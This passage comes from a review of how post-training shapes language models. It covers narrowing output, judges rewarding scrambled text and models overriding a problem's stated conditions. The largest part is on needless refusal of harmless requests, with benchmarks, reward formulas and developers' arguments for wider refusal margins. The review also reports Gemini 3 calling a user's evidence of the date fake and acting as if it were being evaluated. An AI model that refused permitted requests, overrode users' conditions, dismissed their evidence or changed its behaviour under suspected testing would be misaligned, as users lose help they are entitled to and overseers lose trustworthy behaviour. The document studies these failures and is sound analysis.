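where $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ is the model's. If a model imitates people closely enough, it has to repeat itself about as often as they do. With too few examples, the error can go in either direction. The experiments trained small models for particular tasks, so they don't show that a general assistant would stay as varied as people after its later training. They do count against the idea that supervised fine-tuning always narrows output.

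### Collapse without biased preferences

Training on rewards can also narrow output when the rewards are fair. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) showing that common combinations of reward and drift penalty favour concentrated answers. In the first section's calculation, raters preferred one answer 60% of the time, and the trained model gave it 98% of the time. The same calculation applies if that answer really is slightly better, so the other answer almost disappears even without biased rewards.

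Which answer survives could help distinguish this from typicality bias. Fair rewards should favour the better answer even if the base model rarely gave it, while typicality bias favours whichever answer the base model already gave more often. If two answers earn the same fair reward, the ideal solution with the drift penalty keeps their original proportions. Without the penalty, a model that always gives one of them scores as well as one that alternates, so the reward does not preserve variety.

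Some training methods compare answers in a way that causes a more extreme collapse. In *ECHO* (2026), Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained models to rank four responses to a driving situation by how serious their consequences would be. After training, Llama 2 7B ranked the best response first on 99.5% of unseen lists, but when asked to write, it produced almost nothing except the fragment "textt", over and over. Fourteen of the 17 base models tested collapsed in a similar way, onto one token or forms of one word.

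The ranking method uses only the differences between scores, so it barely detects a change that affects good and bad responses equally. Li and colleagues found that training had shifted the models' internal states in the same direction for all responses. In four collapsed models, the shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both good and bad responses, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7. Adding the shift to a copy of the model that hadn't had the ranking training reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size didn't. Adjusting the method to ignore the shift prevented the collapse in the main experiment.

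This is strong evidence that the optimisation method caused the failure. Typicality bias couldn't have caused it, because the base models had assigned extremely low probabilities to most of the repeated tokens. But endlessly repeating "textt" is a different problem from always comparing time to a river. Models trained with standard DPO also didn't collapse in these experiments, even with three times the usual amount of training, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain the sameness in Tülu 3.

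### Whether training also changes a judge's taste

If post-training taught models to prefer predictable writing, the scores they give as AI judges could make the next generation of models even more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested for this preference in two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. The model from each training stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family. They measured each story's predictability by the probability another model gave to each successive token.

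The writing became more predictable, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Compared with the base model's stories, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after that stage and 24.0% less after DPO. For OLMo 2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. This fits the evidence that imitation causes much of the early narrowing.

Training barely changed the judges' estimated preferences. When judges were asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one was even 1 percentage point stronger than its base version's. The test used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about 2.7 points on a typical pair, or 5 points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo 2's base model already favoured predictable stories by about 2.5 points, so that preference could have doubled without the test detecting it.

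These results don't contradict the evidence about human raters, because the typicality account assumes only that the people who supplied the preferences favour familiar text. The results suggest that a model can learn to write more predictably without learning to prefer predictable writing when it judges.

The judges were also asked which was "more creative", a story or the same words in random order. Both base models could tell the two apart, but every trained judge failed, and Zephyr's supervised fine-tuned version preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. All of the judges passed when asked which was "better". A developer who used one of these trained judges to reward creativity could therefore reward scrambled text.

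## Holding to a default against instructions or new evidence

A model that keeps comparing time to a river is repetitive, but it still answers the question. A default does more harm when it violates a condition the user stated, or when new information has made an earlier answer wrong. Some models solve a famous problem instead of the one in the prompt, and others keep an answer after the facts behind it have changed. These failures look similar but probably have different causes, since the same model can show one without the other.

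### Solving the famous problem instead

In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, every mature pair of rabbits produces a new pair each month, so the population follows the Fibonacci numbers. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the puzzle by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model that answered without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and went back to the usual Fibonacci growth.

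The test has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems. The mathematics problems come from 1,100 variants that GPT-4o-mini wrote, five for each of 220 problems from the AIME competition and the hardest level of MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Another model, o4-mini, discarded variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person checked the rest.

One of them asks for the minimum of $x^4 + 4y^2 + 4z^4$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positive and $xyz = 2$, and adds that $x = 1$. Without that last condition, a standard inequality gives a minimum of 16, reached at $x = \sqrt{2}$. With $x = 1$, $y$ must equal $2/z$, and the expression becomes

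$$1 + \frac{16}{z^2} + 4z^4$$

This is smallest when $z^6 = 2$, where it equals $1 + 12 \cdot 2^{2/3}$, or about 20.05. A model that defaults to the usual inequality would answer 16, which the expression can no longer equal.

Jang and colleagues found three patterns in the reasoning text. In "interpretation overload", the model considers several readings of a plain condition and may switch between them. In "input distrust", it treats the condition as a mistake. For example, one model took "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" to be a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones.

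To measure the drift, the researchers checked whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem or of the altered one. Accuracy barely fell until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. When a reasoning model gave a wrong answer, the drift had usually grown as the reasoning went on.

A lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain these failures well. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original AIME problems but only 30% of the altered ones. When the researchers stopped its reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score on the altered problems rose to 51%, while its score on the originals fell to 29%. The model could therefore solve many of the altered problems that it got wrong after reasoning for longer. Adding a hint that the problem contained no typos and that the model must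 follow the instructions also helped. The best version raised its scores on the two altered mathematics sets by 13 and 10 points without lowering its scores on the originals.

### What the comparison shows about reinforcement learning

The table gives the percentage of altered problems that each model solved. It leaves out a comparison of ChatGPT-4o with the smaller o3-mini and o4-mini, because it's unclear how much training those models share.

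| Models | Puzzles, ordinary | Puzzles, reasoning | AIME, ordinary | AIME, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 68 | 37 | 43 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off and on | 65 | 38 | 43 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 73 | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off and on | 66 | 66 | 52 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54 | 51 | 46 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30 | 38 | 46 | 42 |

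The puzzle results are probably more reliable than the AIME results, because the mathematics answer key contains errors. Jang and colleagues print six altered mathematics problems as samples, and at least two have wrong answers. In one, the key lists $x = -1$ as a solution of $(x^2+2x+1)/(x^2-1) = 2$, although this makes the denominator zero. Grading requires an exact match, so a model that correctly answers $x = 3$ gets no credit. Errors like this could penalise reasoning models for checking their work.

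On the puzzles, reasoning lowered the score a lot for both Qwen3 models and Claude, but made little difference for Gemini. Jang and colleagues describe the rigidity as a limitation of models trained with reinforcement learning. However, each of the first four rows compares the same model with and without reasoning, so its training is the same in both columns. Training must have taught the model to reason this way, but either rewards or imitating worked solutions could have done that. In the last two rows, the models differ in their training examples as well as their rewards.

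Open-Reasoner-Zero allows a closer look at the effect of rewards because its developers trained it with a simple right-or-wrong score. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 43% of the altered AIME problems, compared with 51% for Qwen2.5-7B, but it did slightly better on the altered MATH500 problems (40.5% against 38%). The 32-billion-parameter version solved 49% of the AIME set, compared with 46% for its Qwen counterpart. These differences are all within the margin of error. The Qwen models had also gone through post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Open-Reasoner-Zero's reward.

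Jang and colleagues put more weight on another measure, which counts accuracy only among answers that show the model understood the conditions. Open-Reasoner-Zero did worse on this measure in all three comparisons. But the measure probably favours models that write less, because GPT-4o-mini judged understanding by comparing the first 15 paragraphs of an answer with the correct solution. If a short answer fits within those paragraphs and goes wrong, the judge may count it as a misunderstanding and exclude it. A long answer that starts well and goes wrong later stays in the count as an error.

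A right-or-wrong reward could still teach a model to override a problem's stated conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of training problems contain a strange condition because of a misprint, and the answer key matches the intended problem. Another 0.1% contain a strange condition that is deliberate. A model that treats every strange condition as a misprint and solves the corrected problem would earn the reward on about 20 of every 21 of these problems. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which part of reinforcement learning, if any, is responsible.

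### Keeping an answer after the facts change

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when they get new information. For example, a model might be told that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. The correct answer is yes until an update states that the Zibber is an exception. A program works out the correct answer (yes, no or unknown) after each update. The objects have invented names, so a model can't answer from remembered facts about them.

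The 300 conversations about default reasoning use chains of rules like this one. Some of their updates come from sources that differ in reliability. Another 600 conversations are about inheritance, in which properties pass down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks them. An update about one branch should not change the answer for an object on a different branch.

Sadhu and colleagues measured what they call anchoring in sections of conversation where the correct answer had changed by the end. They counted how often the model's final answer was wrong and the same as its first.

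| Model | Anchoring, default reasoning | Anchoring, inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 48.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 3.2% | 0.4% |
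| GPT-5-mini | 2.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-5.1 kept its first answer about eight times as often on default reasoning as on inheritance, which is evidence against a general tendency to do so. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that default reasoning gives a model more chances to hold on to a belief, because its updates include conflicting sources and long chains of exceptions. But Gemma 4 E4B and Llama 3.1 8B kept their first answers more often on inheritance, so neither task is harder for every model.

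The study's main measure makes the problem look more severe. When GPT-5.1's latest answer was yes, it answered correctly after 97.0% of updates that supported the conclusion but only 3.5% of updates that undermined it. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, the expected response to an undermining update is to switch from yes to no, so the measure also counts a switch to "unknown" as an error. GPT-5-mini was right after only 20.3% of undermining updates, yet it rarely ended a section with its original answer, which suggests that many of its errors were not failures to move away from yes.

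Some models seemed to understand an update without changing their answers to match. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B correctly classified an undermining update as weakening the conclusion 80% of the time, but gave the correct new answer only 31% of the time. When the researchers asked about the update's effect first, accuracy on that question fell from 80% to 41%, so part of the apparent understanding had depended on giving the new answer beforehand.

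Turning on reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's anchoring but nearly halved its score on the altered puzzles. This may be because the Zibber has no famous solution to recall, so the model uses the extra reasoning to track the facts, while in the rabbit puzzle it has more opportunity to return to the Fibonacci solution. If so, rewriting the altered puzzles with invented words and less recognisable stories should reduce the harm from reasoning.

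### Trusting its own answer and yielding to contradiction

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both stubbornness and excessive flexibility in one experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how often that model was right. Gemma could see its own first answer in half the conditions, and "xx" replaced that answer in the rest.

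Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. With its first answer visible and no advice from another model, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. When the other model disagreed, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with its first answer visible and 85.0% of the time with it hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

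Simple copying doesn't explain this. In an easier task about odd and even numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own visible answers, so it was still checking the question.

Yet Gemma also gave contradiction too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should become

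$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

That is a drop of 17 points, and the original answer is still more likely to be correct. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as this formula recommends. In the example, its confidence would fall by 43 points to 37%, and it would switch answers. Its reaction to agreement was close to ideal, at about 1.1 times the recommended change.

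An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, but when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually switched its answer if its confidence had been below 77%. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma usually switched if its confidence had been below 96%, although it should have switched only below 70%.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as special sensitivity to contradiction. A general tendency to adopt the adviser's answer could produce much the same result, since a model that is already fairly confident can't overreact much when the adviser agrees. But Gemma wasn't following the advice blindly, since it took the adviser's accuracy into account.

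When the answer was visible and the adviser opposed it, the two errors partly cancelled, and Gemma's confidence was only about 9 points too high. How readily a model changes its answer in an ordinary chat may likewise depend on the balance between these two tendencies.

The experiment didn't compare stages of training, so it doesn't show where either tendency came from. The effect of seeing the answer comes from the prompt, like the extra confidence in a model's own replies described earlier. The base version of OLMo 3 often abandoned correct answers when users objected (see the section on praise), so at least some models give way before any reward training.

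### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access a day early and told the model what year it was. He wrote on X, "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025", as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. According to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*, the model kept answering that it was 2024 and called his evidence fake images and engineered search results. It accepted the date after Karpathy turned on its search tool. It replied, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

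News reports said this happened because the training data ended in 2024 and the search tool was off. The 2024 cutoff explains why the model would guess 2024, but not why it rejected evidence of a later date. Developers release models some time after the training data ends, so a model's estimate of the current date should be later than the end of that data.

The missing search tool is the better-supported explanation, because turning search on changed the answer. This is a single conversation, but it resembles an experiment that changes one variable. A user's report on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, also fits this explanation. Gemini made up links and placed 2026 in the future when the user ran it in a coding tool, while the ordinary Gemini app gave current links. But the two products may differ in more than access to search.

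Lack of search still doesn't explain the accusations of fakery, because a model without search could have accepted the user's word or said it couldn't check. Search also may not always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a LessWrong post, reports that Gemini's reasoning treated 2026 as hypothetical even after it had searched.

A third explanation is that training led the model to treat conversations as tests. Developers train agents on simulated tasks with invented emails, documents and dates. If conversations set after the end of the training data were nearly always simulated, treating them as fiction would have been accurate during training. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another LessWrong post, found that the model often acted as if it was being evaluated when it wasn't. The post also describes getting the model to reproduce the BIG-bench canary string,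 a unique code included in the benchmark so that developers could keep the test out of their training data. Google therefore probably trained the model on some benchmark material.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 tended to suspect it was being tested, but it doesn't show why. The model could have learned the suspicion from text about tests, or training on simulated tasks could have rewarded it. Nobody outside Google can inspect those tasks, and the posts don't compare versions of Gemini trained with and without them.

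One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Google had made the model suspicious by training it to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. That explanation fits Karpathy's conversation poorly, because such training should make a model especially wary of web pages, and this model rejected the user's evidence but accepted its own search results.

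### The missing retraining experiment

Qwen3-32B's anchoring in DereLab is the clearest sign of a limit of ability. The anchoring almost disappeared when the model could write out its reasoning, so the model seems to have the necessary skill but can't apply it reliably in an immediate answer. Gemini's wrong first guess about the year was a gap in knowledge. The answers to the altered puzzles seem to come more from imitating text, since a model can only fall back on Fibonacci's rabbits if it has read about them. None of these findings shows that a reward caused the rigidity, but rewards are still a plausible contributor to the altered puzzle results and to Gemini's suspicion of tests.

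To find out whether rewards make models override instructions, researchers could train four copies of the same model checkpoint. The first would get a right-or-wrong reward on ordinary mathematics problems. The second would get the same reward on a set in which, say, 10% of the problems resembled famous ones but had a condition that changed the answer. The third would imitate worked solutions to the ordinary problems, and the fourth would get random rewards on those problems.

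All the copies would then attempt altered puzzles of kinds that none had practised. If the first copy became more rigid than the starting model while the third and fourth didn't, the reward would be the likely cause. If the third became just as rigid, imitation would be enough to explain the rigidity. The second copy would test whether a better mix of problems prevents it. There is some reason to expect that it would, because a similar change to the training data largely restored abstention in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

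The tests should also include ordinary problems and problems with real misprints. A model trained on many altered puzzles might see tricks in ordinary problems, or take an obvious typo literally and give an absurd answer.

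## Refusing harmless requests

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as turning down a query that sounds harmful but isn't. For example, Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" Python processes, which only means stopping running programs. A model that over-refuses responds to a familiar pattern and misses the detail that changes the answer, much like a model that solves the famous rabbit puzzle instead of the altered one.

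According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a model trained harder to reject harmful requests may also start rejecting harmless ones that resemble them, such as the paper's example, "How to kill a python process".

### Why comply-or-refuse training makes a model cautious

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, according to the company's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. The model had to judge from the prompt whether the user meant harm, and its reward depended on whether it correctly refused.

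Suppose a needless refusal costs 1 point and answering a harmful request costs $L$ points. If the model thinks a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, refusing costs $1-p$ points on average and answering costs $pL$. Refusing is then the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

With $L = 9$, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. It would refuse a question that is 85% likely to be harmless, even if its estimate of the risk were accurate. Training also gives it no incentive to give partial answers, because the reward is defined for only two kinds of response.

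This kind of reward doesn't directly favour refusing the Python question. If the training data included that question, marked as harmless, refusing would lose points. Needless refusals are more likely when the model is unsure what the user wants, or when the training data contains many harmful requests and few harmless ones that look like them.

### How often models refuse needlessly

Benchmarks of needless refusal test models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of these and 200 similar requests that a model should refuse, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench uses borderline requests that look unsafe. A second language model usually decides whether each response is a refusal, but the distinction isn't always clear. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) therefore uses a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a response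 that also refuses safe related requests or scolds the user.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with public weights, most of them from before 2026. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1%, including a request for help with a website that would host debatable content and focus on freedom of speech. The same model refused 4.2% of harmless requests on XSTest and 2.8% on BOLD, a set of ordinary prompts based on Wikipedia, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark produced it.

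Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 (2026) has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. But some models that take audio input still often refuse harmless requests. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses audio queries that only seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%.

### A reward for the answer

In August 2025, OpenAI described the method it had used for GPT-5, which it calls safe-completion training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the new reward as

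$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is how well the response complies with OpenAI's safety policy and $h$ is how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation gets $s = 0$ and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

A user might ask for the electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks, and those specifications could also help someone build a bomb. Using invented scores, a full answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, also for a reward of 0.1. General guidance without the figures might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. For the Python question, a full answer would earn a reward of 1 and a bare refusal 0.1.

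OpenAI illustrates safe-completion training with a question about fireworks. Its older model o3 treated the request as innocent and gave full specifications. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist. A professional who really was preparing a display would probably have preferred o3's answer, so this training can also make a model less forthcoming.

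The new reward may still favour needless caution when the safety grader's scores are hard to predict. If a full answer has an expected safety score of 0.6, a polite refusal with good alternatives can get a higher reward, even if the full answer would have been harmless.

### The controlled comparison and the released products

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and their post-training was otherwise identical. The researchers also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

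They tested all four on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model judged each answer as safe or unsafe, then rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 (a bare refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 4 (a full answer). The table shows the change from refusal training to safe completion.

| Type of request | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
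|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use (intent unclear) | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Harmful | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Higher |

The controlled comparison is good evidence that safety training affects a model's helpfulness, because the rest of the training was the same. For harmless requests, though, the gain was small, and the study doesn't report how often either model refused them. Replacing a bare refusal with a full answer raises the response's score by 3 points, so reducing such refusals by one percentage point would raise the average by only 0.03. The gain could equally come from fewer refusals or from fuller answers to requests that both models accepted.

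The large gain on harmful requests is weak evidence about needless refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. The new training directly rewarded this kind of help, so the test partly measures how well the model learned to do what it was rewarded for.

Human ratings provide a more independent check. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, three to five reviewers compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. In the controlled pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of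 comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

Yuan and colleagues also used 620 prompts about dangerous biology, including some that only appeared risky. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. If that gain came entirely from turning bare refusals into full answers, there would be about 17% fewer refusals as a share of all safe answers. If it came from adding safety advice to refusals, the model might have refused just as often.

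The two models in the controlled comparison also differ in more than the reward. Safe-completion training begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of direct answers, restricted answers, and refusals with alternatives, while the refusal-trained model learned from examples that either comply or refuse. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating the new examples. To separate this effect from the reward's, OpenAI could train both versions on the new examples and change only the reward.

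### Whether models can tell the difference

A cautious model that can't tell harmless requests from harmful ones will refuse many of both. When a model can tell them apart, its needless refusals come mostly from a strict threshold. Al Hasan and Biswas used OR-Bench to measure how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they answer harmful ones, so we can estimate sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$). Here a negative criterion means a model refuses readily. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

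| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Llama 3 8B distinguishes harmful from harmless requests well, and most of its needless refusals come from its strict threshold. With the same ability to distinguish them and a neutral threshold, it would refuse about 2.4% of harmless requests and give unsafe answers to about 2.4% of harmful ones. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, would still get about 24% of each wrong with a neutral threshold, because its main problem is that it distinguishes them poorly.

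These estimates are rough because they count every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal, although some were safe answers, and because the two models Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges often gave different verdicts on which answers were harmful. Their verdicts on needless refusals matched much more closely.

Across all 21 models, the rates of needless refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.03$). Developers still face a trade-off within a single model, because changing its threshold for refusing reduces one error and increases the other. But models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so a better model can make fewer errors of both kinds. Claude Sonnet 5 seems to show the trade-off. Anthropic reports that it refuses malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses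 more harmless ones.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tests 13 models with 72 system prompts. It measures sensitivity, which is how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily. Every model refused more readily when the prompt put refusing first than when it put answering first, with an average criterion of 0.30 compared with 0.55. For a model with a sensitivity of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more readily, without reliably improving their sensitivity.

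Sensitivity ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88, but the three commercial models were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, so their ranking is unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three ordinary code reviews in OverclaimBench, which suggests that a good score on short questions may not carry over to longer tasks.

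A model might correctly classify a request as harmless when asked about it, yet still refuse it because it contains a word like "kill". Low sensitivity in refusals therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to recognise harm. A more direct test would compare each model's classification of a request with its decision to answer or refuse.

Audio models seem to refuse some harmless requests because they fail to understand them. *AOR-Bench* found that the average rate of needless refusal fell for all the models when a written description of the background was added to each recording. The description probably supplied context that the models had missed or misunderstood in the sound.

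A strict threshold also doesn't show which part of training produced it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates were more alike within model families than between them, and attributed this to post-training. But models in a family also share pretraining data, and the difference between families wasn't statistically significant. In a clearer case, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company flags as potentially high-risk. Astra can therefore apply two thresholds with the same underlying ability, although OpenAI doesn't say whether it learned to do this from rewards or example answers.

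### How many needless refusals to accept

Developers argue that a needless refusal, which wastes a user's time, is less serious than an answer that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, which could do enormous damage. In the formula above, a more capable model has a larger $L$, so it should refuse at a lower probability of harm even if its judgment of requests is no worse than before. Anthropic applies this reasoning to Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. Because the model is better at cybersecurity tasks, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepts blocking some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution".

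Separate classifiers in the software around the model make those blocks. Anthropic says that the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics, and that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays complaints that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes blocked a user's first message. The 5% is Anthropic's figure for how often the safeguards triggered, and it apparently includes both justified and mistaken blocks.

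Critics point out that even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that refuses 2% of harmless requests refuses about 20 of them for every harmful request it receives. That many mistakes may be acceptable for requests about biological weapons, but it is hard to justify for questions about shoplifting.

Refusal rates can also differ by the group a prompt mentions. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about hate speech, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that such refusals restrict legitimate discussion of these communities. Frequent refusals don't guarantee safety either,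 as Airavata's unsafe answers show.

Some needless refusals would remain even if a model understood every request perfectly, because the text of a request doesn't always show who is asking. Anthropic deals with this by offering people and organisations it has vetted Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. A vetted biologist can therefore get an answer from Mythos 5.1 that Fable 5.1's safeguards would block.
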